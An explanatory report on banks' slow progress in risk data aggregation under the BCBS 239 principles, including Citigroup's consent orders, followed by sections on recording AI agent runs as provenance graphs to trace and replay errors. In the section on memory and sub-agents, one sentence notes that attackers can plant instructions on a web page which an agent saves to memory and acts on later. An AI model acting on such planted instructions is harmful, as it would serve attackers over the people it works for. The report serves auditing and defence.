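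According to the Committee, the bank applies its controls to every key measure it uses to limit counterparty risk, from whole portfolios down to trading desks and individual counterparties. It also monitors the transfer of data from the source systems to the software that calculates risk, and strictly enforces written agreements about delivery. This monitoring is part of risk management, though another bank might leave it entirely to a separate technology team. When data is missing or wrong, staff follow a documented procedure and make the adjustment in a dedicated application. They follow the same procedure for problems that the data suppliers notice themselves.

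The bank also set up committees solely to oversee its data and measurements for counterparty and market risk. They are the first to hear about a fault in a system, a model or the data. Their members include the owners of the systems, models and reports, the people who use the reports, and the main suppliers of data. They review logs of problems and manual adjustments, and refer serious matters to more senior committees and the chief risk officer.

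A bank can include the amount of manual adjustment among the indicators it reports to the chief risk officer. If that amount keeps rising, the bank's reports increasingly depend on manual corrections, even if every corrected figure is accurate.

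## Where supervisors found banks fell short

In 2013 the Basel Committee surveyed the 30 global banks that had until January 2016 to comply with its principles. Ten said they would miss the deadline, mainly because they were in the middle of multi-year IT and data projects. When the Committee repeated the survey a year later, 14 of 31 banks expected to be late. In the end, only one bank met the deadline.

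### From self-assessment to supervisors' ratings

Banks assessed themselves in the early surveys. The Basel Committee suggested that some of their answers were too optimistic, according to Culp in *Risk aggregation and reporting challenges intensify for banks*. Starting with its March 2017 report, the Committee relied on each bank's supervisors instead.

| Report | Who judged the banks | Banks | Result |
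|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | The banks | 30 | 10 expected to miss the deadline |
| January 2015 | The banks | 31 | 14 expected to miss the deadline |
| March 2017 | Supervisors, on progress in 2016 | 30 | One had complied fully by the deadline |
| June 2018 | Supervisors, on progress in 2017 | 30 | Three complied fully |
| April 2020 | Supervisors, as of the end of 2018 | 34 | None complied fully |
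| November 2023 | Supervisors, as of June 2022 | 31 | Two complied fully |

Forecasts of full compliance by both banks and the Basel Committee repeatedly proved too optimistic. In a March 2017 report, the Committee expected 24 banks to comply fully by the end of 2018, according to Digital Finance Analytics' blog post *2017 G-SIB Banks Revealed*. When supervisors rated the banks as of that date, they found none fully compliant. In the same exercise, 23 of the 34 banks expected to comply fully in 2020 or earlier, the Committee reported in April 2020. By mid-2022, two banks were fully compliant.

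Supervisors rate each bank from 1 to 4 on each of the eleven principles for banks. A 4 means the bank fully complies, a 3 means only minor work remains, a 2 means significant work remains, and a 1 means the bank has not adopted the principle at all.

A bank counts as fully compliant only if it is rated 4 on all eleven principles, so a single 3 disqualifies it. This helps explain how, in the April 2020 report, the number of fully compliant banks had fallen from three to none even though the average rating had risen on every principle and no bank was rated 1 on any principle. The Committee attributed the downgrades partly to banks analysing their own data more thoroughly and widening the scope of their projects.

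Nine banks still needed significant work on Principle 2, which covers data architecture and IT. The Committee regards this principle and the one on governance as foundations for the rest. A bank whose systems don't work together will have trouble reconciling its records and will be slow to answer an unplanned request.

By mid-2022 most banks had a 3 or a 4 on most principles, but every principle had at least one bank below a 4. According to the Basel Committee, average ratings had fallen since 2019 for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports, and had barely changed for completeness, adaptability and clarity. One bank had dropped to a 1 on governance, although the share of banks with a 4 on it had risen.

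### What a falling rating can mean

The average rating can fall even as more banks become fully compliant. Suppose one of ten banks has a 4 for governance, meaning it is fully compliant, and the other nine have a 3. The average is 3.1. If three years later three banks have a 4, three have a 3 and four have a 2, the average is 2.9. The real governance ratings changed in much the same way between 2019 and 2022, with more banks fully compliant and more with low ratings.

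A rating can also fall because the supervisor examined the bank more closely. In the earlier example, lending staff entered a €4 million loan the morning after the bank had paid it out. A supervisor who reads only the bank's reconciliation policy and monthly risk reports may see nothing wrong and give the bank a 3 for accuracy. An inspector who spends weeks at the bank comparing loan files with the ledger may find a dozen loans entered late and give it a 2, even though the bank is no worse than before.

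The Committee suggested that some of the ratings may have been weaker because supervisors in certain countries had turned to more intrusive methods, such as on-site inspections, and because the pandemic had exposed further weaknesses. It did not estimate how much of the decline this explains. Some supervisors had also refined their expectations as they gained experience, so a rating of 3 may not have meant quite the same in 2022 as in 2017.

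The ratings are therefore weak evidence that banks got worse after 2019. They are much stronger evidence that banks had a lot left to do, because an inspector who marks a bank down has usually found a real defect. If tougher inspection explains the decline, the earlier ratings were too generous.

A rating of 2 doesn't show whether a bank's exposure figures are wrong by 1% or by 20%, or whether its staff need two days or forty to produce them. The Committee also kept the ratings of individual banks anonymous. Even if the banks were named, comparisons between countries would be risky because each country's supervisors filled in the template for their own banks.

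### The ECB's fire drill

The ECB's thematic review describes the problems more concretely. Between 2016 and 2018, its supervisory teams ran the same checks on 25 large euro-area banks. They did most of this from their desks, using each bank's description of its systems, assessment of its own progress, list of gaps, and plans and budget for closing them. The ECB added two practical tests, the lineage exercise described earlier and a fire drill on liquidity risk (the risk that a bank runs out of cash to make its payments).

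In the fire drill, each bank had to collect selected figures from across the group at short notice. The ECB wanted to know whether the figures were accurate and complete as well as on time, so it had each bank's internal audit department or validation unit check their quality. Some banks could not deliver the group figures in time, and some had subsidiaries that missed the deadline for their own liquidity figures. A number of banks also could not show that they could produce figures more often in a crisis, because they had no procedure for doing so.

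The ECB reported these results only in general terms and did not say how many banks failed. It had to rely on the banks' own checkers to assess the quality of the figures, and elsewhere in the review it found that validation units were not always independent or adequately staffed. The missed deadlines are therefore harder to dispute than any judgement about accuracy.

Ordinary reporting was slow too. At a few banks, reports on credit risk or interest-rate risk took around 60 days to appear in normal times, and around 30 days even under stress. A few banks produced some reports only about every 90 days. At a bank with both problems, the board would receive the figures for the end of March at the end of May. By the time the next set arrived at the end of August, those figures would be about 150 days old.

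Some of the delay came from how banks stored their data. The ECB found huge amounts of it on printed paper, in scanned documents and in Word and Excel files, where software cannot easily add it up. The better banks had chosen in advance which monthly figures they would produce weekly or daily in a crisis, and some of them aimed to take most decisions within 24 hours.

None of the 25 banks had fully implemented the principles, and several had plans that ran to the end of 2019 or beyond.

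### What changed after 2018

The ECB sent each of the 25 banks its findings. In June 2019 it wrote to all the large banks it supervises. In that letter, *Supervisory expectations on risk data aggregation capabilities and risk reporting practices* (2019), it reported that the review had "raised severe concerns" and urged the banks to make substantial improvements in good time.

Five years later the ECB called the progress "generally insufficient". Its May 2024 guide mentions large miscalculations of key risk ratios and limits, and many monthly risk reports that took 40 or more working days to produce. Forty working days is eight weeks, so a report on the position at the end of January would arrive at the end of March.

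The ECB grades its banks every year in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. In the 2023 round, risk data was the worst-rated part of internal governance. Banks had a growing number of corrective measures still to complete, most of them from on-site inspections.

Those inspections were part of a campaign that the ECB began in 2022 and planned to run for three years. It covered about a third of the banks under its direct supervision. According to the ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025), inspectors found management boards that paid too little attention to risk data, old systems too inflexible for a quick response in a crisis, and manual workarounds with weak controls. Banks often corrected the same data by hand repeatedly because nobody had fixed it at the source.

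In 2024 the ECB also reviewed a sample of banks with different business models. Every bank had a data governance framework, a set of rules and responsibilities for looking after data. But some had no clear criteria for which subsidiaries the framework covered, and others left out subsidiaries that met their criteria. Many frameworks did not cover data all the way from capture to the final report. Banks also repeatedly failed to give a believable date for finishing the work.

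A bank can now show a supervisor its policies, committees and data dictionary and still be unable to produce the figure the supervisor asks for. This differs from the failure in 2008, when many banks had no such framework.

### Why the repairs took so long

The causes supervisors name have hardly changed in a decade. Banks run old systems that they built or acquired separately, and fixing one often depends on fixing another. For instance, a bank that wants to replace its collateral spreadsheet with a proper database may first need a common customer identifier, which requires changes to every subsidiary's loan system. Several banks underestimated these dependencies in their plans.

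New technology can make a bank's data more disorganized. One bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 report had set up several data lakes, which are central stores for large volumes of raw data. Different parts of the group managed them differently, so some data went unused and some was duplicated. The bank later made an inventory and found that its spending on the lakes did not always match business needs. It then closed or merged some of them, though local rules, budgets and a shortage of experts made this hard in some countries.

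Where systems do not connect, staff compile data by hand, which works until the number of requests goes up. During the pandemic and other recent shocks, supervisors wanted more detailed figures more often, and some banks went back to labour-intensive manual reporting that they might not have been able to keep up through a long downturn. One bank had mostly collected totals at group level and realised only under stress that it needed data on its exposures to individual counterparties.

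Fixing these problems is expensive, and the programmes were often short of money. The Committee blames boards and senior managers who gave the work low priority. The ECB goes further and treats management boards and poor project management as root causes of the slow progress.

In its 2018 review, the ECB found that boards and senior managers generally did not know the limitations of their risk reports. Some banks put serious concerns about data in footnotes or commentary. A director who sees a tidy table every month has little reason to approve years of spending on the systems behind it, and without that spending staff must keep producing the table by hand. This partly excuses the boards, but less so after several public reports on the subject.

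The work banks had to do also kept changing as they launched products, bought other banks, moved data to outside suppliers and took on new kinds of risk. Many also extended their programmes to accounting and supervisory reports. That may have been the right decision, but it delayed completion and partly explains why some banks missed their target dates.

### Banks that thought they had finished

In 2023 the Basel Committee found that banks tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors rated them. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant, and some of these had done so for several assessments, even though they were still running multi-year programmes to fix faults across their data.

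The Committee explains that most of these banks read the principles narrowly and regarded their wider data problems as a separate matter. Suppose a bank applies the principles only to its monthly credit-risk report for the board. It automates and reconciles that report, then declares itself compliant. Its capital figures for the supervisor come from other systems and contain frequent errors, but the bank has left them out of scope. The bank can therefore sincerely believe that it complies while also running a programme to fix those errors.

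Each bank is responsible for defining how far the principles apply within its business, so it can set a narrow scope. In 2023 the Committee called for a broader minimum scope that covers all material subsidiaries and business lines, and includes financial and supervisory reporting as well as risk reporting.

Later self-assessments were more modest. Since 2023 the ECB has required the management body of each large bank to sign an annual report on the bank's data quality, together with answers to a questionnaire. In the 2024 round, the 105 participating banks generally did not think they fully met the ECB's expectations yet. Both the required signature and two years of inspections may have encouraged candour, and the ECB's published results don't separate their effects. Banks also have a reason to answer optimistically, because the answers affect their annual grade.

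### Letters before penalties

The Committee found in 2023 that when a bank fell short, supervisors mostly sent a follow-up letter or told the bank to commission an independent review. They very rarely demanded extra capital, restricted payments to shareholders or limited the bank's business, even when progress was poor.

The Committee did not fully explain this preference, but it is understandable. The principles are guidelines with few hard thresholds, and some countries never wrote them into their own rules. A bank accused of insufficient "adaptability" can dispute what the word requires, so a breach is harder to prove than a missed statutory capital ratio. And a bank that has to replace its loan system will need years to do so whether or not it is fined.

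The ECB acknowledges that repairs are costly, slow and risky. A bank that rushes a new system into service to satisfy its supervisor could end up with worse data. Banks also rarely record what poor data costs them, which makes a severe penalty harder to justify.

A bank can answer each supervisory letter with a new plan instead of fixing the problem. In its 2019 letter, the ECB asked banks for timely improvement, but many of the same structural faults remained in 2024. In its 2023 report, the Committee urged supervisors to consider extra capital requirements, restrictions and fines for banks with long-standing problems. It also recommended more inspections and fire drills, which would give supervisors firmer evidence to act on.

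Campbell (2026), in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*, reported that public citations by US federal banking regulators had fallen steadily for ten years under both Democratic and Republican administrations. These citations cover every kind of misconduct and exclude confidential findings, so the decline is only indirect evidence about risk data.

### Citigroup

The best-known exception is Citigroup. In 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, placed it under consent orders. A consent order is a binding public order that a bank accepts without a trial, and it stays in force until the regulator lifts it. The OCC had found Citigroup's risk management, internal controls and data governance inadequate for a bank of its size and complexity, according to Butcher's *This could be good news for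 Citi people*.

The fines below come from 凤凰网's *350亿美元风险被漏算，华尔街巨头再翻车* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

| Year | Authorities | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | United Kingdom | $56.3 million | Inaccurate financial reporting |
| 2020 | United States | $400 million | Long-standing failings in risk management and data governance |
| 2024 | United Kingdom | $78.5 million | Weak trading controls, including an error that briefly sent European shares down in May 2022 |
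| 2024 | United States | $136 million | Too little progress in repairing its data management |

The $400 million fine was for failings in risk management generally, including data, not for breaking BCBS 239. The July 2024 fine is more relevant here because it punished the bank for being slow to fix its data.

In December 2025 the regulators lifted their 2024 additions to Citigroup's order, Butcher reports, but the 2020 orders were still in force in October 2026. That month, the bank was hoping to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 to persuade regulators to end them, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

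A new error became public in November 2026. Citigroup had understated risk-weighted assets at a European trading unit by $35 billion, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *Citi incorrectly booked trades, underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion, sources say* (2026). Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its risk, and regulators use this total to set how much capital the bank needs. The unit, a British securities subsidiary, had measured the risk of some trades with an internal model that regulators had not approved for them. When staff recalculated with the standard method, the total rose sharply.

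An employee discovered the understatement in the summer, and the bank moved about $3 billion of capital into the subsidiary, according to 凤凰网's *花旗发生350亿美元记账失误* (2026). The money stayed within the group, so it was not a loss. But the transfer equalled nearly 9% of the missing $35 billion, which gives an idea of how much capital can depend on one entry in a risk system. At least two managing directors responsible for reports to regulators left their posts that autumn. Citigroup told Reuters that the subsidiary had met its minimum requirements throughout and that the main bank was unaffected.

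Reconciliation might well have missed this error, because the fault was in the rule applied to the trades. A checker would have needed to know which model the system used and whether the regulator had approved it for that purpose.

The error came to just under 3% of the group's roughly $1.2 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and opinions differed on how much it should count against the bank. Analysts at Wells Fargo led by Mike Mayo considered it immaterial from a regulatory point of view and argued against holding banks to a standard of zero mistakes. Sheila Bair, a former chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, agreed that it was not huge for a bank of this size, but thought any slip would complicate the bank's efforts to have the orders lifted (金融界's *英国子公司低估风险资产350亿美元 花旗(C.US)解除美国监管限制之路蒙阴影* (2026) quotes her and other experts). Mayo's point is fair, but a regulator deciding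 whether to lift the orders would still want to know why the bank's controls had let the unit use an unapproved model.

Citigroup was fined $400 million in 2020, paid again in 2024 and was still under orders in 2026. This doesn't show that fines are ineffective, because there is no comparable bank that received only supervisory letters. In the Basel Committee's 2022 assessment, 29 of the 31 banks also fell short, and most supervisors had used milder measures than fines.

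The orders did get senior management's attention. Jane Fraser, the chief executive, has called getting them lifted her first priority, and the bank hired thousands of people for the work. Supervisors name inattentive management as one of the main causes of failure, and binding orders seem to have done more to correct it at this bank than letters did elsewhere. An order that stays in place until the bank has finished the work may also be a better incentive than a fine, which the bank pays once.

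### The ECB's tougher line

The ECB has been moving towards firmer measures in stages. Under the approach it described in February 2025, a bank with deficiencies gets a timetable with intermediate milestones. If the bank misses them, the ECB can impose binding measures and eventually periodic penalty payments, which accumulate while the bank fails to comply. This answers part of the objection to penalties, because a bank can avoid them by meeting achievable milestones and does not have to replace all its systems at once.

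The ECB was already closer to using such powers on climate risk. Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026) reported that the ECB was signalling a shift from remediation to enforcement against banks that had not fixed deficiencies in this area.

The ECB still names risk data among banks' structural weaknesses, although their internal governance has improved. The average overall grade of the banks it supervises also improved, from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025, the best result since 2016, according to the consultancy iason (2026). For 2026, the ECB planned further targeted inspections and escalation against persistent deficiencies, according to PwC Legal's summary of its programme.

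The ECB has a new reason to press the point, because it is concerned that some banks cannot add up their exposures to a large private credit manager. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks, and the market is worth more than €1 trillion worldwide. A bank may lend to such a fund, to the investors behind it and to the companies it owns, all through different departments. If the fund's manager gets into difficulty, the bank has to find and add up all of these exposures, which is much the same problem that banks had with Lehman Brothers.

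### What remained hard in 2026

In its January 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee described the principles as a continuous effort. Besides lineage, it singled out unplanned reports, which some banks still find very hard to make timely, accurate and complete, especially in a crisis or when a supervisor asks about a new risk.

International banks also have difficulty combining figures from subsidiaries that use separate systems and answer to supervisors with different expectations. Some respond by setting one standard for the whole group. This spares staff from working to several sets of rules, though the standard presumably has to be strict enough for the most demanding country.

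Some banks also still struggle with resistance to change, scattered responsibilities and senior managers who pay too little attention. The newsletter contains no new ratings, so it does not show how many banks have these problems. Its most practical suggestion is for banks to produce unplanned reports in good times, when a late or wrong answer does little damage.

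## How an agent's run can be recorded as a provenance graph

Suppose the bank asks an AI agent to calculate its exposure to the shipping group. The agent reads loans of €124 million, derivatives of $55 million and collateral of €30 million from the bank's tables. It takes the exchange rate from its memory, a store of notes it keeps from one run to the next. The rate that day is 1.10 dollars per euro, but the agent uses a rate of 1.00 from an old note. It calculates 124 + 55 − 30 = 149 and stores an exposure of €149 million instead of the correct €144 million.

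The error is easy to miss because €149 million is plausible and within the €150 million limit. The agent chose its own steps, so an analyst who suspects the figure needs a record of this particular run that links the €149 million to everything that went into it.

### The W3C standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a widely used vocabulary for such links, *PROV-DM* (2013), which describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a number. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

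In PROV, a person, an organisation or ordinary software can also be an agent, so the analyst, the bank and a spreadsheet program could all be agents in the same graph as the AI agent.

Four of the standard's relations do most of the work:

| Relation | What it connects | In the exposure run |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it drew on | The calculation *used* the rate of 1.00 |
| was generated by | An entity to the activity that produced it | The €149m *was generated by* the calculation |
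| was derived from | An entity to an earlier entity that affected it | The €149m *was derived from* the loan total |
| was attributed to | An entity to a responsible agent | The €149m *was attributed to* the AI agent |

The first three links point back in time, so the analyst can start from a result and follow them to its origins.

Derivation is harder to establish than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the agent might have read the shipping group's credit rating just before the calculation without the rating affecting the €149 million. The standard provides a way to record a derivation but doesn't specify how to determine whether one occurred.

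### Why a log in time order is not enough

Most software keeps a log, a list of events in the order they happened. Suppose the agent also looked up the current rate of 1.10 for a footnote in its report. A simple log would list both rates and then the calculation, and the analyst would have to work out from the result which rate the agent had used. The analyst could do that here because the calculation is short, but it would be much harder if the agent had read 200 figures and written a program to combine them.

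OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, arranges the log as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes the basic record as a span, which covers one unit of work. Each span has a name, start and end times, an identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. All spans with the same trace identifier make up one trace, even if they come from different programs or data centres.

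The exposure run would be the top span, and the memory read and the calculation could both be spans directly beneath it. The analyst could see how long each took and whether it failed. But the analyst also wants to know whether the output of one went into the other, and the tree shows only that both were parts of the run. Engineers can add that information by storing the values on each span or by using OpenTelemetry's optional links between spans, which imply a causal connection. Such connections are the basic structure of a provenance graph.

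### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

The W3C standard predates language models, so it has no specific terms for a prompt or a model call. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The team had found that agent software often recorded prompts and responses separately from the rest of a computing job, so researchers could not trace a response's later effects.

Their provenance model treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool execution or call to a language model as an activity. A call uses a prompt and a particular language model, and generates a response. The record includes the language model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on the response, a "was informed by" link connects the tool's execution to the call. Prompts and responses are entities, like ordinary data, so an unbroken chain of links can run from a sensor reading through a prompt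 and a response to the setting of a machine.

Souza and colleagues extended Flowcept, an existing open-source provenance system, to record agents' runs. A programmer adds one line above the code of each tool, and Flowcept then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. The programmer also puts a wrapper around the language model, which saves each prompt and response along with the model's details. A central service gathers the records into a database while the job is running. The agent doesn't have to report anything, but a tool that the programmer forgot to mark would be missing from the graph.

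The team applied the model to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, and a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next layers. Another program scores the options, and the AI agent uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to choose one. A print can have thousands of layers, and the agent takes its earlier choices into account, so a mistake on layer 2 can affect every later layer.

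Souza and colleagues give five example queries:

- Trace a decision back to the first sensor data and the experiment's setup.
- Look up the decision for layer 2, the options with their scores, and the reasoning.
- Retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision.
- Follow a decision forward to the last layer.
- Find where faulty data began and which later results it affected.

The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team used a computing job that mimicked the printing process. The trial shows that a single graph can answer all five queries. For the query about reasoning, however, it returns the model's own words, which may not give the real reason for its choice. Souza and colleagues did not report how much recording slowed the job, how much storage it took or how often a link was missing or wrong.

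### Nine relations and six levels of detail

W3C's relations describe how something came about. They cannot express whether a piece of evidence is a good reason to believe a conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore proposes nine relations, some from the W3C standard and some new:

| Relation | Meaning | In the exposure run |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The calculation received the rate of 1.00 |
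| Generate | A step produced an item | The calculation produced the €149m |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The €149m replaced the previous day's exposure |
| Derive | An item's content is a transformation of another's | The €149m contains the loan total as one of its parts |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The €149m set off a warning that the limit was near |
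| Depend on | A step would have gone differently without an item | With the current rate, the agent would have divided by 1.10 |
| Support | An item's content is a reason to accept a claim | The loan table backs up the statement that loans are €124m |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | A second note gives a different rate for the same day |
| Invalidate | Newer evidence makes an item unusable | The current rate of 1.10 rules out the old note |

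The old exchange rate influenced the €149 million figure, since replacing it with 1.10 changes the result. But it doesn't support the figure, because a rate from months ago is no reason to think that today's exposure is €149 million. A document can also support a figure without influencing it. For example, a valuer's certificate for €30 million supports the collateral figure even if the agent never opened it.

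The survey's test for support takes an item's content as given. If the note contains only "dollars per euro: 1.00", with no date, a reader applying the test would have to accept it as support until someone added an "invalidate" link. A date would let the reader see immediately that the rate was old.

An auditor needs both kinds of relation. The survey describes a reduced graph for checking evidence, which keeps only support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation. This is enough to assess whether a claim has good grounds, but an auditor couldn't use it to reconstruct what an agent did, because two different runs can have the same reduced graph. Software can log some of the nine relations directly, such as use, but others, such as support, require someone's judgement.

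The survey also distinguishes six levels of detail at which software can record a run: the whole run, each step, each tool call, each parameter (a value passed to a tool), each claim in the output, and each token (a short piece of text that a model processes). A record of parameters would show the wrong exchange rate, because it includes the divisor and its source. A record of tool calls without their parameters might show only that the agent read its memory and then ran a calculation. The survey recommends tracing parameters for agents that use tools. Finer records need more storage and expose more private data, and they don't necessarily contain more of what an auditor wants. Even a record of every token would not show whether the agent would have acted differently without the note.

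### Tracing the €149 million back and forward

The part of the graph behind the €149 million looks like this:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of €149m | was generated by | Calculation |
| Calculation | used | Loans of €124m, derivatives of $55m, collateral of €30m and a rate of 1.00 |
| Loans, derivatives and collateral | was generated by | Queries to the bank's tables that day |
| Rate of 1.00 | was generated by | Memory read |
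| Memory read | used | Saved note |
| Saved note | was generated by | Memory write during a run in March |
| Memory write | used | Exchange-rate table as it stood in March |

The analyst starts at the top and compares each input with the bank's records. The loans, derivatives and collateral match, but the rate does not, because the exchange-rate table now contains 1.10. The graph narrows the search to four inputs, but the analyst still needs a second record to find the wrong one, as in reconciliation.

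Going further back, the analyst finds that the note was correct when the agent saved it in March. The agent's mistake was to rely on an old note for a figure that changes daily. If the analyst only corrected the note to 1.10, the agent could repeat the mistake the next time the rate changed.

The analyst then follows the links in the other direction to find out what the error has affected. Three activities used the €149 million:

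- A reporting program copied it into the risk report for the board.
- A monitoring program warned lending staff that the bank had only €1 million of room left under the limit, when it had €6 million.
- A second AI agent refused the group a new loan of €4 million, because 149 + 4 = 153. With the correct figure, the total would have been €148 million and the loan would have fitted within the limit.

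After tracing the error back to its origin in the note, the analyst should also follow every path forward from the note. Suppose the agent used the same note that morning to calculate exposures to two other customers. Those exposures don't derive from the €149 million figure, so tracing forward only from that figure would miss them.

A forward trace gives the analyst a list of records to check, and some of them may be right. If the shipping group had asked for €10 million instead of €4 million, the second agent would have been correct to refuse, since even €144 million plus €10 million is over the limit.

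### Memory, sub-agents, summaries and overwritten files

The exposure example works neatly because every item has a clear source and a single value. Real runs are often messier.

The trail to the note in March crosses from one run into another, but the survey defines its graph for a single run. To connect the runs, the memory has to store where each note came from. The survey recommends keeping the source, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. Without this information, the analyst could trace the rate to the agent's memory and no further. All the memory systems in the survey offer at least partial support for tracing what they write and retrieve, but none fully handles conflicts between notes or checks notes against evidence. Some security tools do both by monitoring the memory from outside, but they track how the agent uses a note during the current run and don't keep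 the note's history. That history also matters for security, because an agent can save instructions that attackers planted on a web page and act on them much later.

A different gap appears when an agent hands part of its work to another. Suppose the main agent asks a sub-agent to convert the derivatives into euros and gets back "€55 million". The main agent's record then contains no exchange rate. W3C's delegation relation, "acted on behalf of", connects the two agents, but the analyst also needs the sub-agent's steps. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises engineers to give each agent its own name and to have the calling agent record the hand-off. The analyst can then trace the €55 million to the sub-agent's record and find the rate there. This may be impossible if another company runs the sub-agent and doesn't share its record.

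Free-text summaries are probably the hardest case. If an agent reads 40 documents about the shipping group and writes a one-page summary, the software can easily record that the writing step used all 40. But when someone later finds an error in one document, a forward trace flags the entire summary and everything other agents wrote from it. After several rounds of summarising, the trace may flag nearly every record, which makes it of little use.

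Linking each claim to its source would help, but the agent has reworded and merged the material, so someone has to judge which source each sentence relies on. Until then, the survey's reduced graph contains "candidate" links, which mean only that a source could have contributed. The survey describes reliable tracing through summaries and paraphrases as an open problem. For important figures, engineers can partly avoid this problem by having agents pass numbers to one another as separate values, each with its own source, instead of putting them in a paragraph.

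Files and database entries can also change after an agent has used them. When the bank's staff discover the error, they correct the stored exposure from €149 million to €144 million. The record of the refused €4 million loan still points to that entry, so an auditor who follows the link a week later finds €144 million and cannot see why the second agent refused.

W3C defines an entity as having fixed aspects, so the €149 million and €144 million figures are two entities, and the second is a revision of the first. The refusal used the first. The survey's "update" relation also records which version replaced which. To support this, the system has to save the old content or keep numbered versions. Many logs could fail to meet this requirement because they store only a file's name and location, which stay the same when its content changes.

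### Shared formats, storage and testing

A bank that buys agents from several companies will want the agents' records to use the same terms, just as its departments need a common data dictionary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for operations such as calling an agent, executing a tool and retrieving data.

The terms are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, each release of the conventions from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the old name could miss newer records. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the project moved this part into a separate repository in June 2026 so that it could develop independently. As of 21 August, the new repository had no official release.

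Shared names also don't guarantee that the useful content is recorded. Under the conventions, software leaves out the messages sent to a model unless someone chooses to record them. An auditor of the exposure run might therefore find the model's name and the length of its input but not the input itself, which contained the rate of 1.00. *From Agent Traces to Trust* adds that few formats cover all of reasoning, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems.

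Storage is one reason to record less. The survey lists it among the drawbacks of detailed tracing but gives no figures. A language model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. If a run has 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, software that saves the full input every time would store 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. Saving each piece of text once and linking every call to the pieces it used would take 100,000 tokens plus the links, about a twenty-fifth as much. A provenance graph suits this second method because the same entity can appear in any number of "used" links.

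Small records can also cause trouble. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions used to create a separate event for every message. Long conversations produced so many events that engineers found them hard to search and connect, and the project changed the design.

There is also little evidence on how accurate provenance graphs are. The survey lists 25 entries for benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and none of them evaluates the full chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action and any repair. Benchmarks that label relations generally cover only one, such as whether a source supports a claim. The list isn't exhaustive and its ratings were not independently checked, so a suitable test may exist.

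Such a test is hard to design because people can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. One person might think the clerk's request triggered the memory read, while another might think the agent's plan did. A test that accepted only one graph would partly measure whether the system agreed with the person who drew it. The survey suggests, among other options, scoring each link separately and giving more weight to links on which several people agree.

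A bank could run a simpler test of its own, similar to a supervisor's fire drill. Staff would plant a wrong exchange rate in a test copy of the system, let the agents work for a day, and ask an analyst to find every affected record. They would then rerun the same work with the correct rate, compare the two sets of records, and count how many affected records the analyst missed. Because the agents may choose different steps the second time, staff would need to hold those steps fixed or repeat the comparison several times.

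## What a trace can show about why an agent acted

In the exposure run, the agent took an old exchange rate of 1.00 from a note in its memory and stored €149 million instead of €144 million. The trace shows that the agent read the note. An auditor would also like to know whether the note caused the error or the agent would have got the figure wrong anyway.

### Where the links in a graph come from

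*From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts the links in a provenance graph by their origin:

| Kind of link | Where it comes from | In the exposure run |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The surrounding software logs it during the run | The calculation received the rate of 1.00 |
| Inferred | A person or model adds it afterwards, by judgement or experiment | With the current rate, the agent would have stored €144m |
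| Self-reported | The agent states it | The agent writes that it used the latest available rate |

Software can log that the agent read the note, because the read is an event in the run. Showing that the note changed the outcome would require comparing this run with one in which the note was missing, and that run never took place. The survey therefore treats "depend on" links as always inferred.

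The survey also warns against giving a single accuracy score to a graph that mixes recorded and inferred links. A graph with 95 recorded links, all correct, and five inferred links, three of them wrong, is 97% accurate overall, even though most of its causal links are wrong.

Recorded data can still narrow down where a run went wrong. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that ran a scientific simulator with very long output. Some agents received the output directly, while others had to look it up in a file with the help of an outline. The researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls and searched every result the agents had received, which let them establish without a human or model judge whether an agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it. Agents with the outline computed the right value about as often as the others but answered with it less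 often, so the loss came after the computation.

### Replaying the run with and without the note

To test whether the note mattered, an analyst can restore the system to the moment before the agent read its memory and let the agent continue. The analyst could do this 20 times with the note and 20 times without it.

With the note, 18 of 20 replays give the wrong exposure. In the other two, the agent checks the bank's rate table and gets €144 million. Without the note, one of 20 replays is wrong, because the agent doesn't convert the dollars. The error rates are 90% and 5%, a difference of 85 percentage points. The samples are small, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 58 to 93 points, but even 58 points would be a large effect.

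The analyst already knows that the original run failed, but still needs the replays with the note because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA* with agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. They took 62 failed runs, restored each at a randomly chosen step, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Anyone who had changed something at that step and looked only at the new result could have credited the change with those successes.

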